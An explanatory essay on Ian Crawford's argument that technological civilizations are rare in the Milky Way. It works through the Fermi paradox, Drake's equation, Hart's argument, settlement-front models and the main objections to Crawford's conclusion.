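# Ian Crawford's answer to the Fermi paradox: "Maybe we are alone in the galaxy after all"

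## Crawford's argument: a galaxy can be colonized quickly, and ours has not been

In the July 2000 issue of Scientific American, the astronomer Ian Crawford argued that ours may be the only technological civilization in the Milky Way, meaning the only population of beings or machines whose technology an observer could detect from afar. A civilization with starships could settle the whole galaxy in a small fraction of the galaxy's age, yet none has settled Earth. Crawford concluded that such civilizations are probably very rare, and that perhaps no other has ever existed in our galaxy. Many astronomers expect them to be common, because the galaxy has 100 billion or more stars and has had billions of years to produce them. The mismatch between that expectation and the lack of any evidence of other civilizations is the Fermi paradox, which Crawford explains by their rarity.

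Crawford worked at University College London at the time, mostly on the thin gas and dust between the stars. He is now a professor at Birkbeck, University of London. His staff page there, *Prof Ian Crawford*, describes a move from fifteen years of observational astronomy into planetary science, above all the study of the Moon, and astrobiology, the study of where life might arise in the universe. Ten years before the article, his *Interstellar travel* (1990) reviewed proposals for ships faster than a tenth of the speed of light: rockets powered by pulsed fusion or antimatter, sails pushed by lasers, and ramjets. He thought the scale of the undertaking made it unlikely for several centuries, but a delay of that length hardly matters to the paradox, which concerns millions of years.

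### Fermi's question, Drake's equation and Hart's Fact A

The paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch at Los Alamos where everybody was. For *Where Is Everybody?*, Jones gathered letters from his three surviving companions at that lunch, Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York. Teller thought about eight people were there, while the other two thought there were four. York guessed the year was 1951, but Konopinski remembered that on the walk to lunch they talked about a New Yorker cartoon in which little green men carry off the city's trash cans. The cartoon appeared in May 1950, which points to the summer of that year. Only York recalled that Fermi then roughly calculated the chances of earthlike planets, of life on them, and of humans given life, as well as how long high technology lasts. According to York, Fermi concluded that visitors should have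 come long ago and many times over.

Scholars dispute whether that makes the paradox Fermi's own. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, argued that Fermi doubted interstellar travel but never doubted extraterrestrials, and that the phrase "Fermi paradox" first appeared in print in 1977. The claim about the phrase seems sound, but the claim about Fermi relies heavily on York's memory that Fermi thought interstellar flight might be impossible, never worth the effort, or beyond the lifespan of a civilization. York told Jones that he remembered those remarks much less clearly and that Jones should probably discount them. Gray's excerpt from the letter omits both that warning and the calculations. In any case, Ćirković (2016), in *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem*, seems right to reply that a problem's name has no bearing on its force.

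York's version of the calculations closely resembles a formula that the astronomer Frank Drake wrote in 1961, as the agenda for the first meeting on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). The Drake equation is a product of seven factors:

$$N = R_* \times f_p \times n_e \times f_l \times f_i \times f_c \times L$$

N is the number of civilizations in the galaxy whose signals we could detect now. R\* is the number of suitable stars that form each year, f_p is the fraction of them with planets, and n_e is the number of planets per system that could support life. f_l is the fraction of those planets on which life appears, f_i is the fraction of planets with life that produce intelligence, and f_c is the fraction of intelligent species that develop detectable technology. L is the average number of years a civilization stays detectable. The SETI Institute's *Drake Equation* page compares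 the formula to counting the students at a university by multiplying the yearly intake by the length of the course. The first six factors give the intake, and L is the length of the course. The people at the 1961 meeting guessed that about one new civilization appears each year, although they had real knowledge only of the first factor.

The Drake equation has no term for colonization. It counts each civilization once, on its home planet, until that civilization ends. People have proposed adding such a term, though Drake thought it unnecessary. The omission matters a good deal here because a civilization that spreads would occupy many stars and might long outlast its home planet.

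The astronomer Michael Hart based his argument on that possibility in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975). He began with what he called Fact A, that no intelligent beings from outer space are on Earth now. Visitors may have come in the past, but none stayed. Hart reasoned that if such beings existed, they would eventually have achieved space travel and colonized the galaxy as we have colonized the Earth. Since they are not here, he concluded that they do not exist.

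He knew this was too hasty and spent most of the paper on rival explanations of Fact A, which he sorted into four classes.

- **Physical explanations**, on which space travel is infeasible. At a tenth of light speed a trip to Sirius takes 88 years, but the crew could sleep through it, live much longer than we do, or raise children on board. Hart also worked out the fuel. If a fusion rocket turns a third of its nuclear energy into motion, a ship that must both speed up and stop needs about nine times its own weight in hydrogen, which he called a modest requirement.
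- **Sociological explanations**, on which extraterrestrials have chosen not to come, or have destroyed themselves. A taste for contemplation might explain why the inhabitants of one planet stayed at home in 600,000 BC. To explain Fact A it would have to hold for their descendants in every later millennium as well, and for every other species in the galaxy.
- **Temporal explanations**, on which they are still on their way. Hart calculated that a frontier moving at a tenth of light speed would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years, or about twice that if each colony paused for as long as the voyage had taken. Others could still be travelling only if they set out within the last two million years of a history of some ten billion, which would be a remarkable coincidence.
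- **Past visits**, which leave open why, in all the time since, nobody came and stayed.

Hart concluded that we are probably the first civilization in the galaxy, and that an extensive radio search is probably a waste of money.

David Viewing, an engineer, independently published a similar argument in the same year. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, credits him as the first to make the paradox explicit: all our logic tells us "that they must be there. And yet we do not see them." Viewing did not conclude, as Hart did, that the galaxy is empty. He left open two possibilities, that intelligent life is much rarer than people believe or that somebody has kept our region of space in its natural state. Gray notes that he wanted people to search for probes as well as signals. The absence alone does not settle the matter, and most of the argument for an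 empty galaxy consists of eliminating the alternatives.

### Why radio silence carries little of the weight

Crawford divides the paradox into two observations: nobody has picked up an alien radio signal, and nobody has found evidence of a visit. He puts little weight on the radio silence, because searches had covered only a small fraction of the possible stars, frequencies, power levels and times. In a companion article in the same issue of Scientific American, *Where They Could Hide*, the physicist Andrew LePage quantified how much the searches had covered.

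LePage took the best-searched channel, near 1.42 gigahertz, where hydrogen emits, and calculated how far away a transmitter of a given strength would have to be for searches to miss it. For comparison, he used the radar beam of the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico, then the most powerful on Earth, with an effective strength of nearly 10^14 watts. Searches had completely ruled out such a beam only within about 50 light-years, and all of them would have missed one beyond about 4,000 light-years. Much stronger transmitters would be detectable much farther away, so LePage concluded that civilizations able to use the whole output of a star (about 10^27 watts), let alone of a galaxy (about 10^38), do not seem to be common. But the Milky Way could be full of civilizations slightly more advanced than ours, millions of them, without our having detected one.

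A third article, by the electrical engineer George Swenson, explains why so many could go unheard. A transmitter sending five bits a second in all directions would need more than 7,000 times the electricity-generating capacity of the United States for a one-square-metre antenna 100 light-years away to pick up the signal. A narrow beam needs far less power, but the sender and receiver have to be pointing at each other.

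Radio astronomers had detected no signals from other civilizations by 2000, but the galaxy could still be full of civilizations that stay at home. Crawford's case rests on the absence of visits, so he needs to show that visitors would have had time to get here.

### How fast a settlement front moves

Suppose that a civilization sends colonists to a few of the nearest planetary systems. Each colony spends some time establishing itself and then sends out ships of its own. The moving edge of the colonized region is the settlement front, and its average speed is the length of one hop divided by the time that a full cycle takes, travel plus delay:

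$$v = \frac{d}{d/s + T}$$

Here d is the distance between colonies, s is the speed of the ships, and T is the delay before a colony launches its own ships. Crawford assumed colonies 10 light-years apart, ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, and a delay of 400 years. Each voyage takes 100 years, so with the delay, the colonization front advances 10 light-years every 500 years, or 2% of the speed of light. The galaxy is 100,000 light-years across, so the front crosses it in five million years.

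Crawford called the delay the greatest uncertainty in the calculation. He suggested a reasonable upper limit of 5,000 years, roughly the time between the first cities and spaceflight, and got a crossing time of about 50 million years. The table compares both of his cases with the age he used for the galaxy, 12 billion years, and adds two with ships ten times slower.

| Ship speed (share of light speed) | Delay at each colony | Front speed (share of light speed) | Time to cross the galaxy | Share of the galaxy's age |
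|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 years | 2% | 5 million years | 0.04% |
| 10% | 5,000 years | 0.2% | 51 million years | 0.4% |
| 1% | 400 years | 0.7% | 14 million years | 0.1% |
| 1% | 5,000 years | 0.17% | 60 million years | 0.5% |

With the long delay, ships ten times slower add less than a fifth to the crossing time, because the colonists spend nearly all of it on the ground. The argument therefore holds up fairly well even if propulsion is much worse than assumed. The delay could also be much longer without undermining the argument. Crossing the galaxy takes 10,000 hops in a line, so for the crossing to last 12 billion years, each colony would have to wait more than a million years before sending anyone onward.

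An illustration in the article, with calculations by the magazine editor George Musser, assumes that each colony founds just two more every 500 years. In it, the galaxy fills after 7,500 steps, or 3.75 million years. Distance, not population growth, sets this pace. Thirty-seven doublings would produce a colony for each of 100 billion stars in under 20,000 years if the ships could travel far enough.

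Crawford's calculation assumes that in every generation, enough colonies all along the edge of the settled region keep launching ships. Other modellers have let colonies die out or lose interest, and found that colonization is then slower and patchier. Crawford's formula gives the time in which a determined civilization could fill the galaxy, but does not estimate how determined civilizations are.

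### Billions of civilizations, if the optimists are right

Crawford's argument depends on how many civilizations have arisen as well as on how long colonization takes. If the galaxy had produced only three, it would not be surprising that none had contacted us. So he asked how many civilizations the views of SETI optimists implied.

Crawford began with an estimate by Paul Horowitz, a Harvard physicist and a leader of the field, who expected at least one radio-transmitting civilization within 1,000 light-years of the Sun. That region holds about a million sunlike stars, and at the same density, the whole galaxy would have about 1,000 civilizations today. The number that exist at one time equals the rate at which they form multiplied by their average lifetime. This is the Drake equation with its first six factors combined into one. If civilizations last 1,000 years each, 1,000 of them can exist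 now only if one arises every year. At that rate, 12 billion would have arisen over 12 billion years. Could all of them have come and gone without leaving a trace here?

Crawford repeated this reasoning in 2026 with rounder figures. He set the Drake equation's first six factors to one, so that a technological civilization arises each year, and got about 10 billion over the history of the galaxy. Roughly one star in ten would then have hosted a civilization at some time, though only one in a hundred million would host one now. The nearest would probably be several thousand light-years away, beyond the reach of our radio searches so far. Short lifetimes would therefore explain why we have heard no radio signals, but they are harder to accept as the whole explanation for the silence, because an enormous number of civilizations would still have had the chance to travel.

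The total depends heavily on the assumed lifetime. If 1,000 civilizations exist today, the galaxy has produced 12 million in all if each lasts a million years, but only 12,000 if each lasts a billion. Crawford replies that long lifetimes raise a different problem, since a civilization that survives for tens of millions of years has time to cross the galaxy even on his slower timetable. He also assumed that civilizations form at a constant rate, a generous assumption for the early galaxy, where the carbon, nitrogen and oxygen that life uses were scarcer. The figure of 10 billion is an estimate based on an optimistic reading of the Drake equation, and Crawford uses it to cast doubt on that reading.

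### The alternatives that Crawford rejects

In the Scientific American article Crawford allows four ways to reconcile common civilizations with an untouched Earth. They follow Hart's list, with some changes.

Crawford rejects outright the suggestion that interstellar flight is infeasible, because no known principle of physics or engineering forbids it and engineers have already sketched ships that might reach 10 to 20% of light speed. This establishes that the trip is possible but leaves open whether anyone would pay for it, and his own 1990 review had stressed the cost.

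Crawford uses his estimate of how long colonization takes to answer the suggestion that civilizations are exploring the galaxy but haven't reached us yet. The first civilization able and inclined to colonize the galaxy could have finished before any competitor evolved, perhaps billions of years ago, when Earth had only microbes and was open to settlement.

The remaining two explanations are that civilizations can travel between the stars but choose not to, and that they are nearby but have decided not to interfere with us (the zoo hypothesis). Crawford groups these with the idea that civilizations destroy themselves first, and objects that all three work only if civilizations are few, because one exception among billions would be enough to fill the galaxy. Suppose each civilization independently has a 99.9% chance of never colonizing anything. The probability that all of them stay put is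 99% for ten civilizations, but about one in 20,000 for 10,000 civilizations. The calculation would not hold if some cause acted on every civilization alike, and most of the serious replies to Crawford look for such a cause.

Crawford also gives reasons why some civilizations might colonize. A species with an urge to spread would have had an evolutionary advantage on its home planet and might carry the urge into space. Colonists might go for political or religious reasons. The first civilization in the galaxy would find nothing in its radio searches and might set out to discover why. Survival could also be a motive, because stars eventually burn out. Hundreds of millions of sunlike stars already have, and if civilizations were common around them, Crawford asks, did they all just allow themselves to become extinct? These motives are guesswork, and humanity is his only example of a technological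 civilization, but his argument doesn't require most civilizations to have any of them.

### The argument in steps

Put in order, the argument runs like this.

1. On the usual optimistic assumptions, millions or billions of technological civilizations have arisen in our galaxy.
2. Travel between the stars at about a tenth of light speed is physically possible.
3. A civilization that kept founding colonies could fill the galaxy in roughly 5 to 50 million years, far less than the time available.
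4. Among so many civilizations, at least one would very probably have done so.
5. Nobody has taken over Earth, and nobody has found a trace of a visit.
6. So the optimistic assumptions are probably wrong: technological civilizations are very rare, and ours may be the only one the galaxy has produced.

The last step is an inference to the best explanation. Crawford compares the hypotheses that might account for a known fact and accepts the one that explains it most plausibly. This is not a deduction, and some of the best-known criticism applies only to a deductive version. Freitas (1985), in *There Is No Fermi Paradox*, called the argument a "formally invalid inference". Gray listed several assumptions Hart had made: that interstellar travel is feasible, that colonists would fill the galaxy quickly, that Earth would be among the worlds they took, and that the galaxy would stay colonized for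 millions or billions of years. He wrote that any of these might be false, and so the argument cannot be valid. But doubtful premises make a conclusion doubtful without making the reasoning invalid, and Crawford himself allowed that his arguments might turn out "wide of the mark". Gray's list is more useful as a guide to which premises to doubt. In the 2000 article, Crawford defends feasibility and speed at some length but says almost nothing about whether a colonized galaxy would stay colonized.

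Crawford says we can be sure that nobody took over Earth, because we would not be here if they had. But by the same reasoning, any species that evolves on its own planet and asks Fermi's question will find that planet unclaimed, however crowded the galaxy is. An unclaimed Earth is therefore weaker evidence against colonization of the galaxy than it seems. A lack of artefacts elsewhere in the solar system would not have this problem, but nobody has searched for them thoroughly.

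### Rare civilizations, common life

Crawford's conclusion concerns technological civilizations. In 2000 he was optimistic about life itself and saw every reason to believe that the galaxy was teeming with it. Astronomers had by then found Jupiter-mass planets around more than three dozen sunlike stars, and fossil bacteria 3.5 billion years old suggested that life took hold on Earth almost as soon as conditions allowed. On this view, the obstacle to technological civilization had to come after life began.

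Crawford did not think the chemistry of the galaxy could explain the delay. Older stars tend to have fewer of the heavy elements that life needs, but the star 47 Ursae Majoris has the same mix of elements as the Sun and is about 2.5 billion years older, and many millions of stars are like it. He preferred a biological explanation. For more than three billion years Earth had only single-celled organisms, and animals appeared about 700 million years ago, which suggested to him that the step to complex life is improbable. Complex life did not guarantee a civilization either. The dinosaurs dominated the planet for 140 million years without producing one, and an accident ended their dominance.

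The long wait for animals is weak evidence that complex life is improbable, as Crawford partly recognized. Bacteria may simply have needed that long to fill the air with oxygen, in which case complex life might appear elsewhere after a similar wait. By 2026 Crawford was less definite about where the improbable step lies and included the origin of life itself among the candidates. This change is compatible with the rarity answer, which requires at least one very unlikely step somewhere between a lifeless planet and a starship. A galaxy full of microbes would fit that answer as well as a sterile one. Because only observations could show which step is the unlikely one, Crawford rejected Hart's advice to give up on radio searches. In 2000 he wanted them to continue, alongside a search for past life on Mars and telescopes that could look for signs of life in the air of Earth-sized planets.

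## Objection one: expansion may be slow, patchy or unseen

Crawford's crossing time of 5 to 50 million years assumes that a new colony can launch its own ships within 5,000 years. If each step outward took a few million years instead, nobody would have had time to cross the galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague William Newman thought steps that long were likely. In *Galactic Civilizations* (1978), they accused Hart of confusing a ship's speed with the speed of the settlement front. Hart did allow for a pause at each colony, but only for as long as the voyage took.

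### A front that waits for people

Newman and Sagan began with a limit on growth. Suppose a population grows by 2% a year, as humanity's did when they wrote, and takes over new planets in a sphere that expands at the speed of light. After 500 years it will have filled every habitable planet within about 160 light-years as densely as the Earth. From then on it must grow more slowly, because the expanding sphere doesn't add planets fast enough. Any civilization that lasts must therefore cut its growth to nearly zero, probably before it builds starships. Slow growth delays colonization, since settlers take a very long time to fill a new planet.

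To estimate the speed of the front, they adapted equations that ecologists use for the spread of animals such as muskrats. The population of each planet grows until the planet is full, and people leave faster as it gets more crowded. The interior of the settled region is already full, so only the worlds near its edge supply colonists to new ones. The front then moves at roughly

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{D\gamma}{2}}, \qquad D = \frac{\psi\,(\Delta x)^2}{6}$$

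Here γ is the yearly growth rate of the population, ψ is the share of it that emigrates each year, and Δx is the distance between habitable planets. D combines ψ and Δx and measures how readily the population spreads.

Newman and Sagan put habitable planets about 10 light-years apart, the spacing Crawford later used for his colonies. They assumed population growth of 0.01% a year, a sixth of the human rate in the centuries before 1750, and emigration of one ship of 10,000 people per century from a planet of ten billion. With these values the settlement front advances about three light-years in a million years, slower than the Voyager probes, and would take some 30 billion years to cross the galaxy. The nearest civilization would have to last about 30 million years for its front to reach us, or 13 billion years if its population did not grow. (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, in *The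 Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019), quote a threshold of 3 million years from the version published in 1981.) Newman and Sagan doubted that civilizations go on colonizing for so long. They concluded that Earth is unsettled because "there are too many worlds to be conquered", not because civilizations are rare.

They called the effect of their assumptions on this result "entrancingly weak", but it seems stronger than that. If people emigrate as heavily as Europeans did to eighteenth-century North America, and travel 100 light-years at a time, the necessary lifetime given by the formula falls from 30 million years to about 100,000.

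The equation probably exaggerates the delay too. It treats emigrants as a fluid spreading gradually through space, whereas a real ship would deliver 10,000 people at once to a place ten light-years away. Even at Newman and Sagan's growth rate, those settlers would number ten billion after about 140,000 years and could then send out ships at the full rate. Ten thousand such hops would take 1.4 billion years, which is far slower than Crawford's estimate but still much less than the age of the galaxy.

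Overcrowding is a doubtful motive for expansion. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues argue, as one of them, Jason Wright, had with others in 2014, that ships could hardly carry away enough people to relieve an overcrowded planet, and that most human migrations probably had other causes. If crowding doesn't drive expansion, slow population growth doesn't imply that settlement spreads slowly.

Newman and Sagan also expected few habitable planets near the Sun to be much older than the Earth, which would leave a slowly expanding civilization little time to reach us. In his 2026 paper, Crawford cites estimates that the average rocky planet in the galaxy is about seven billion years old. If technology takes as long to evolve elsewhere as it did here, the typical civilization would have arisen about 2.5 billion years before ours.

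Even if colonization spread slowly, a civilization could still send a single ship to explore. Newman and Sagan accepted this, and supposed that nobody had come because nobody yet knew of our civilization. But Crawford points out that for billions of years Earth has had a biosphere that distant astronomers could observe, and we have no sign that anyone came to investigate it.

### Gaps behind the front

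In *The Fermi Paradox* (1998), Geoffrey Landis proposed that civilizations could expand quickly and still miss places. In his model, ships have a maximum range, so a civilization can settle only the stars closest to it. Messages between stars take years, so each colony soon develops its own culture. Each colony has a probability P of continuing to colonize, in which case it settles every free star within range. Otherwise, it never settles any.

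This makes settlement a percolation problem, like whether water can get through porous rock when some of the pores are blocked. Suppose every star has six neighbours within range. A colony's settlers came from one of them, which leaves five to settle. If all five were always free, settlement would keep going as long as P was above one in five, since each colonizing world would then found more than one other colonizing world on average. In practice, some of the five may already have been settled from elsewhere, so the threshold is higher, at about 0.312 on a cubic grid.

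Below that value, colonies that have stopped expanding eventually surround all those that have not, and expansion ends. Far above it, settlers reach nearly everything. Near the threshold, very large settled regions exist next to very large empty ones, and Earth could be in an empty one without being special. Landis set P at one third, just above the threshold. He assumed about five neighbours because he had found five single, roughly sunlike stars within 30 light-years of us.

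This model is attractive because it requires no theory of alien motives, only that they vary. But it works only if P is small or close to the threshold, and Landis had no evidence that it is. If two colonies in three went on colonizing, only about one star in 700 would be surrounded on all six sides by colonies that had stopped.

It also needs every colony to last for ever and never change its attitude. Keith Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, relaxed these assumptions one at a time, keeping P at one third. He first let each colony die after 20 steps of the simulation. When a colony on the enclosing shell died, the colonizers trapped behind it could get out, and settlement went on to reach every site. He then gave each colony a 1% chance per step of changing its attitude, and the region filled up again. If colonies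 were very short-lived, the whole civilization might die out before this happened. Otherwise Wiley's objection seems right, since a gap can last for billions of years only if the colonies around it never die or change their attitude.

Using real star positions makes less difference. Daniel Cartin's *Quantifying the Fermi paradox in the local Solar neighborhood* (2014) replaced Landis's grid with the 5,481 known star systems within 130 light-years of the Sun. Ships with a range of about ten light-years could reach six neighbouring systems on average, so the grid was a fair approximation. In the simulations, colonists reached the Sun only for some combinations of range and P, and they could occupy many other systems without reaching it.

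Cartin also reports an earlier model by Thomas Hair and Andrew Hedman, who let every colony try again at each step. The gaps in their model were at most about 30 light-years wide. If Earth were in a gap that wide, there would be colonists within 15 light-years of us, where radio searches have ruled out a beam as strong as Arecibo's.

### Drifting stars and mortal colonies

These percolation models treat stars as stationary, but real stars drift past one another at around 30 kilometres a second. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues included this drift in their simulations and assumed that only some planets are fit to settle. They called this limit the Aurora effect, after Kim Stanley Robinson's novel in which settlers reach a habitable world and find they can't live there.

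The drift of the stars sets a minimum speed for the settlement front. A colony with no suitable star in range can wait until one passes, and meanwhile its own star carries it into new territory. The fastest stars move at about 100 kilometres a second, so settlement would cross the galaxy in at most 300 million years, no matter how slow the ships are or how short their range. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues found that this limit held whether colonies could launch a new ship every 100 years or every 1,000.

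They also estimated that the region behind the front would fill in a billion years or less, at least inside the Sun's orbit around the galaxy. This assumes ships that travel at only 30 kilometres a second, about as fast as the interplanetary probes we can already design. For 100 billion systems to take ten billion years to fill, each colony would have to wait about 270 million years between launches. These estimates support Crawford more strongly than his own calculation does, because they don't depend on his fast ships.

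Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues then let colonies die, and the result became much less favourable to him. In the long run, new settlements balance the ones that end, and the share of suitable planets with a living colony settles at

$$X = 1 - \frac{T_l}{T_s}$$

where T_l is the average time between a colony's launches and T_s is the average lifetime of a colony. If colonies last twice as long as the interval between launches, half of the suitable planets are occupied at any time. If they last less than one interval, settlement dies out.

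The team checked this with 117 simulations of 10,000 systems each, in which ships travelled at 1% of light speed and had a range of 10 light-years. Colonies could build ships quickly, but often had to wait for a suitable star to come within range. In one run, a colony lasted 125,000 years but needed about 210,000 on average to launch a ship, so by the formula the settlers should all have died out. Instead, they survived in small clusters of suitable planets and kept resettling one another's worlds, with large empty regions in between. In a run with such clusters, a system had an 89% chance of going a million years without settlers. When colonies lasted a million years and 3% of systems were fit to settle, the chance was about 10%.

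Earth could have gone unvisited for a million years even in a galaxy with many spacefaring civilizations. Nautilus' *Galactic Settlement and the Fermi Paradox* frames the question as whether anyone has settled the solar system recently, not whether anyone ever visited. The distinction is fair, because a colony that lasted 10,000 years and ended four billion years ago would almost certainly have left nothing for geologists to find.

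But a million years is a short time on this scale, and the team chose it largely because their simulations did not run much longer. If settlers arrive at random, a planet with an 89% chance of avoiding them for one million years has an even chance of avoiding them for six million, and about one chance in 100,000 of avoiding them for a hundred million. The model therefore suggests that settlers came to Earth repeatedly and left, and Crawford can fairly ask how life here kept its own evolutionary history despite those visits.

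Alien settlers may have avoided Earth because its native life was incompatible with theirs, an idea that Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues take from earlier work. This could apply to all the colonies of one civilization, since they would share a biology, but it would not keep away machines or settlers who preferred asteroids to planets.

### Technology that levels off

The astronomer Robin Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe*, questions whether civilizations ever become powerful enough for us to notice. He assumes that technology everywhere levels off at a stage more advanced than ours, without another leap comparable to the use of electricity. He also assumes that a modest number of civilizations in the galaxy have reached this stage. His rough guess is about 100,000, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale between a single civilization and one for each of the ten billion or so stars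 that are not small red dwarfs. He calls his approach "radical mundanity", meaning that the dullest explanation physics allows is the most likely.

On this view, nobody encloses stars to collect their light, because it is impossible or nobody needs that much power. Nobody keeps a powerful beacon running for millions of years, because of the expense. Corbet cites signs that our own progress may already be slowing: smaller gains in computer chips, a fall in energy use per person in the United States since 1979, and a study that found patents and papers becoming less disruptive. These trends cover only a few decades of one civilization, so they are very weak evidence of where technology must stop.

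A plateau would explain the lack of giant structures much better than the lack of colonists. In the simulations with drifting stars, ships no faster than our probes were enough to settle the galaxy. Corbet accepts that we could perhaps reach the nearest stars with technology close to today's, so he adds two reasons for civilizations to stop exploring. They may fear that self-replicating probes would turn on their makers, and they may get bored after finding several neighbours at their own level.

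Corbet admits that this may be the weakest part of his argument, since it requires either enough civilizations to make exploration dull or a universal reluctance to send such probes. Physics might impose the same technological limit on every civilization, but nothing comparable would make them all equally cautious or bored, and Crawford's argument requires only one exception among Corbet's 100,000.

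### How much the searches could have missed

Other civilizations might also be visible already, in places we haven't searched. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues cite two studies that found radio searches have covered only a tiny share of what there is to search. In one of them, published in 2018, Wright and others compared concluding that nobody is out there to declaring the ocean free of dolphins after finding none in a small pool's worth of its water.

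Astronomers can also search in the infrared for Dyson spheres, which are shells or swarms of collectors that would surround a star, absorb its light and give off the energy again as heat. Corbet reports no definite detection from any search for technosignatures. An infrared search can rule out civilizations that capture a large share of the light from the stars it covers, but it would miss colonists who use only as much power as we do. Crawford adds that abandoned structures may not last long without maintenance, so even a galaxy that once had many builders might have few such structures now.

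Crawford conceded in 2026 that a lack of evidence counts as evidence of absence only after a sufficient search, and that in many respects "we are far from having done so". He also discusses a worry from Stanisław Lem's novel *Fiasco*, in which astronomers treat every signal as natural unless it is clearly artificial, and have so many theories that they can explain away almost anything.

He doubts that this accounts for the silence, because some civilizations might want us to notice them and because we could hardly overlook a colonized planet in our own solar system. The concession barely weakens his argument, which never relied much on radio silence, but it does mean that new instruments could overturn his conclusion. According to Corbet, the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope now under construction, might pick up the ordinary radio leakage of a civilization like ours up to 650 light-years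 away.

### What an untouched Earth can tell us

Crawford relies most on the fact that nobody ever took over the Earth. This evidence is subject to a selection effect, because any species asking Fermi's question will find its own planet unclaimed. Two hypothetical galaxies each have a billion planets on which a technological species will evolve if nobody interferes. In the first, nobody colonizes anything, and a billion species appear. In the second, colonists take all but a thousand of the planets early on, and a thousand species appear. Every species that appears in either galaxy finds its home planet untouched, so none of them can tell from this which galaxy it is in.

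Crawford could reply that the empty galaxy produces a million times as many such species, so a species in our position is more likely to live there. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone may reason from their own existence in this way, so it would be risky to rest the rarity answer on it.

No one has found traces of alien colonists in the parts of the solar system searched so far beyond Earth. This is better evidence for Crawford than their absence from Earth, because colonists could have settled Mars or mined the asteroids without preventing humans from evolving.

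The selection effect also can't explain an untouched Earth unless some planets escape settlement. If settlers arrive at random, even as rarely as in the clustered simulation, a planet is so unlikely to stay unsettled for the 700 million years since animals appeared that we should not expect even one such planet among 100 billion. An untouched Earth in a long-settled galaxy makes more sense if settlers keep passing over the same planets, either because they can't live there or have decided to leave them alone.

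## Objection two: civilizations may perish, stay at home or hide

Slow ships and short-lived colonies matter only if civilizations try to settle other stars, and perhaps few do. Civilizations may destroy themselves or fall to a natural disaster before they build starships, prefer to stay at home, or already be nearby and hiding. Crawford replied to all these suggestions in 2000 that one exception among billions of civilizations would be enough to fill the galaxy.

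### Civilizations that die young

During the Cold War, people who thought civilizations destroy themselves mostly had nuclear war in mind. *Fermi's Paradox* (Ćirković 2009), a review of the proposed answers, added newer dangers such as engineered diseases, and natural ones such as comets and supervolcanoes. Around Tau Ceti, a nearby sunlike star, the colliding debris may have about twelve times the mass of the belt beyond Neptune, so any planet like ours there probably suffers many more impacts. Earth's history is a poor guide to how common such disasters are, because observers can exist only on a planet that has not suffered too many of them.

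How short would lives have to be? The physicists Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, used a shortened Drake equation:

$$N = N_{EH} \times f \times \frac{L}{L_s}$$

N_EH is the number of Earth-like habitable planets in the galaxy, which they put at a million. f is the fraction of those planets that produce a technological civilization. They set f to one and assume that each planet produces only one civilization in its history. L is again the average lifetime of a civilization, and L_s is how long a planet can support life, about five billion years. On these figures, a new civilization arises every 5,000 years. If there is usually no more than one at a time, L can be at most about 5,000 years.

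Rahvar and Rouhani stress that this is an upper bound under optimistic assumptions, not a prediction. It also depends heavily on the inputs. They consider anything from 100,000 to ten million habitable planets plausible, and the bound falls from 50,000 years to 500 across that range. If only one planet in a thousand produces a civilization, the bound rises to five million years.

The assumption that we are alone now is the doubtful step, since radio searches could easily have missed a few other civilizations. Rahvar and Rouhani themselves calculate that two civilizations with ships at a tenth of light speed would need about 200,000 years to find each other, and they accept that lifetimes between 5,000 and 100,000 years are also consistent with the lack of detected signals. They are less careful when they call our view of the sky a complete census of the last 100,000 years of the galaxy, because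 we see each star at only one moment of its past. Signals from a civilization 1,000 light-years away that broadcast for a few centuries and stopped 50,000 years ago would have passed the Earth long before anyone had a radio.

### One exception in ten billion

Short-lived civilizations would explain the radio silence, but Crawford asks about all the civilizations that have ever existed, roughly 10 billion on the optimistic view.

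Suppose that each of N civilizations has the same small probability p of expanding across the galaxy, and that what one does has no bearing on the others. The chance that none of them expands is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

The chance of silence falls to 5% when pN is about 3. With 10 billion civilizations, p would have to be below about 3 in 10 billion for the chance to exceed 5%. It is hard to think of a fact about politics or psychology that would hold so reliably. With the million civilizations that Rahvar and Rouhani's figures imply, the limit is 3 in a million, which is still very demanding. With a hundred civilizations it is 3%, and a general reluctance to travel would be enough to explain the silence.

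Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2024) make the point less formally in *Is the apparent absence of extraterrestrial technological civilizations down to the zoo…*, in a passage that appears in Centauri Dreams' *Galactic ‘Nature Preserves’ over Deep Time* (2024). They argue that civilizations must vary in how prone they are to destroy themselves or to colonize. The more civilizations there have been, the more of them will have been likely to survive and colonize, yet we see none of these.

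The number at that end depends on how lifetimes are distributed, though, and a large number of civilizations doesn't guarantee any. Suppose 10 billion civilizations last 1,000 years on average. If the yearly risk of extinction never changes, each has a chance of e^(-5,000) of lasting the five million years that Crawford's faster crossing takes, so the expected number of survivors is effectively zero. With the same average lifetime, about a hundred would last that long if all of them survived for 500 years and each doubling of age after that left a quarter as many. In this second case the risk falls with age. The reply therefore works only if some civilizations become safer as they get older, which they might do by spreading to other stars, for example.

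### Causes that act on everyone

The formula also fails if the fates of civilizations are linked. Let q be the probability that some single cause stops them all. The chance of silence is then

$$q + (1-q)\,e^{-pN}$$

which is never less than q, however many civilizations there have been. If p is one in a million and N is 10 billion, independent choices would produce silence with a probability of e^(-10,000). A 1% chance of a common cause raises that to 1%. Crawford therefore has to argue that a common cause is less plausible than rarity, and multiplying civilizations doesn't help him do it.

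Ćirković applies a standard he calls non-exclusivity, a term he takes from the astrophysicist and novelist David Brin. It favours explanations that rely on few separate causes. By this standard, nuclear war is a weak explanation, and weaker than some other proposals, because the politics of one planet is unrelated to the politics of another.

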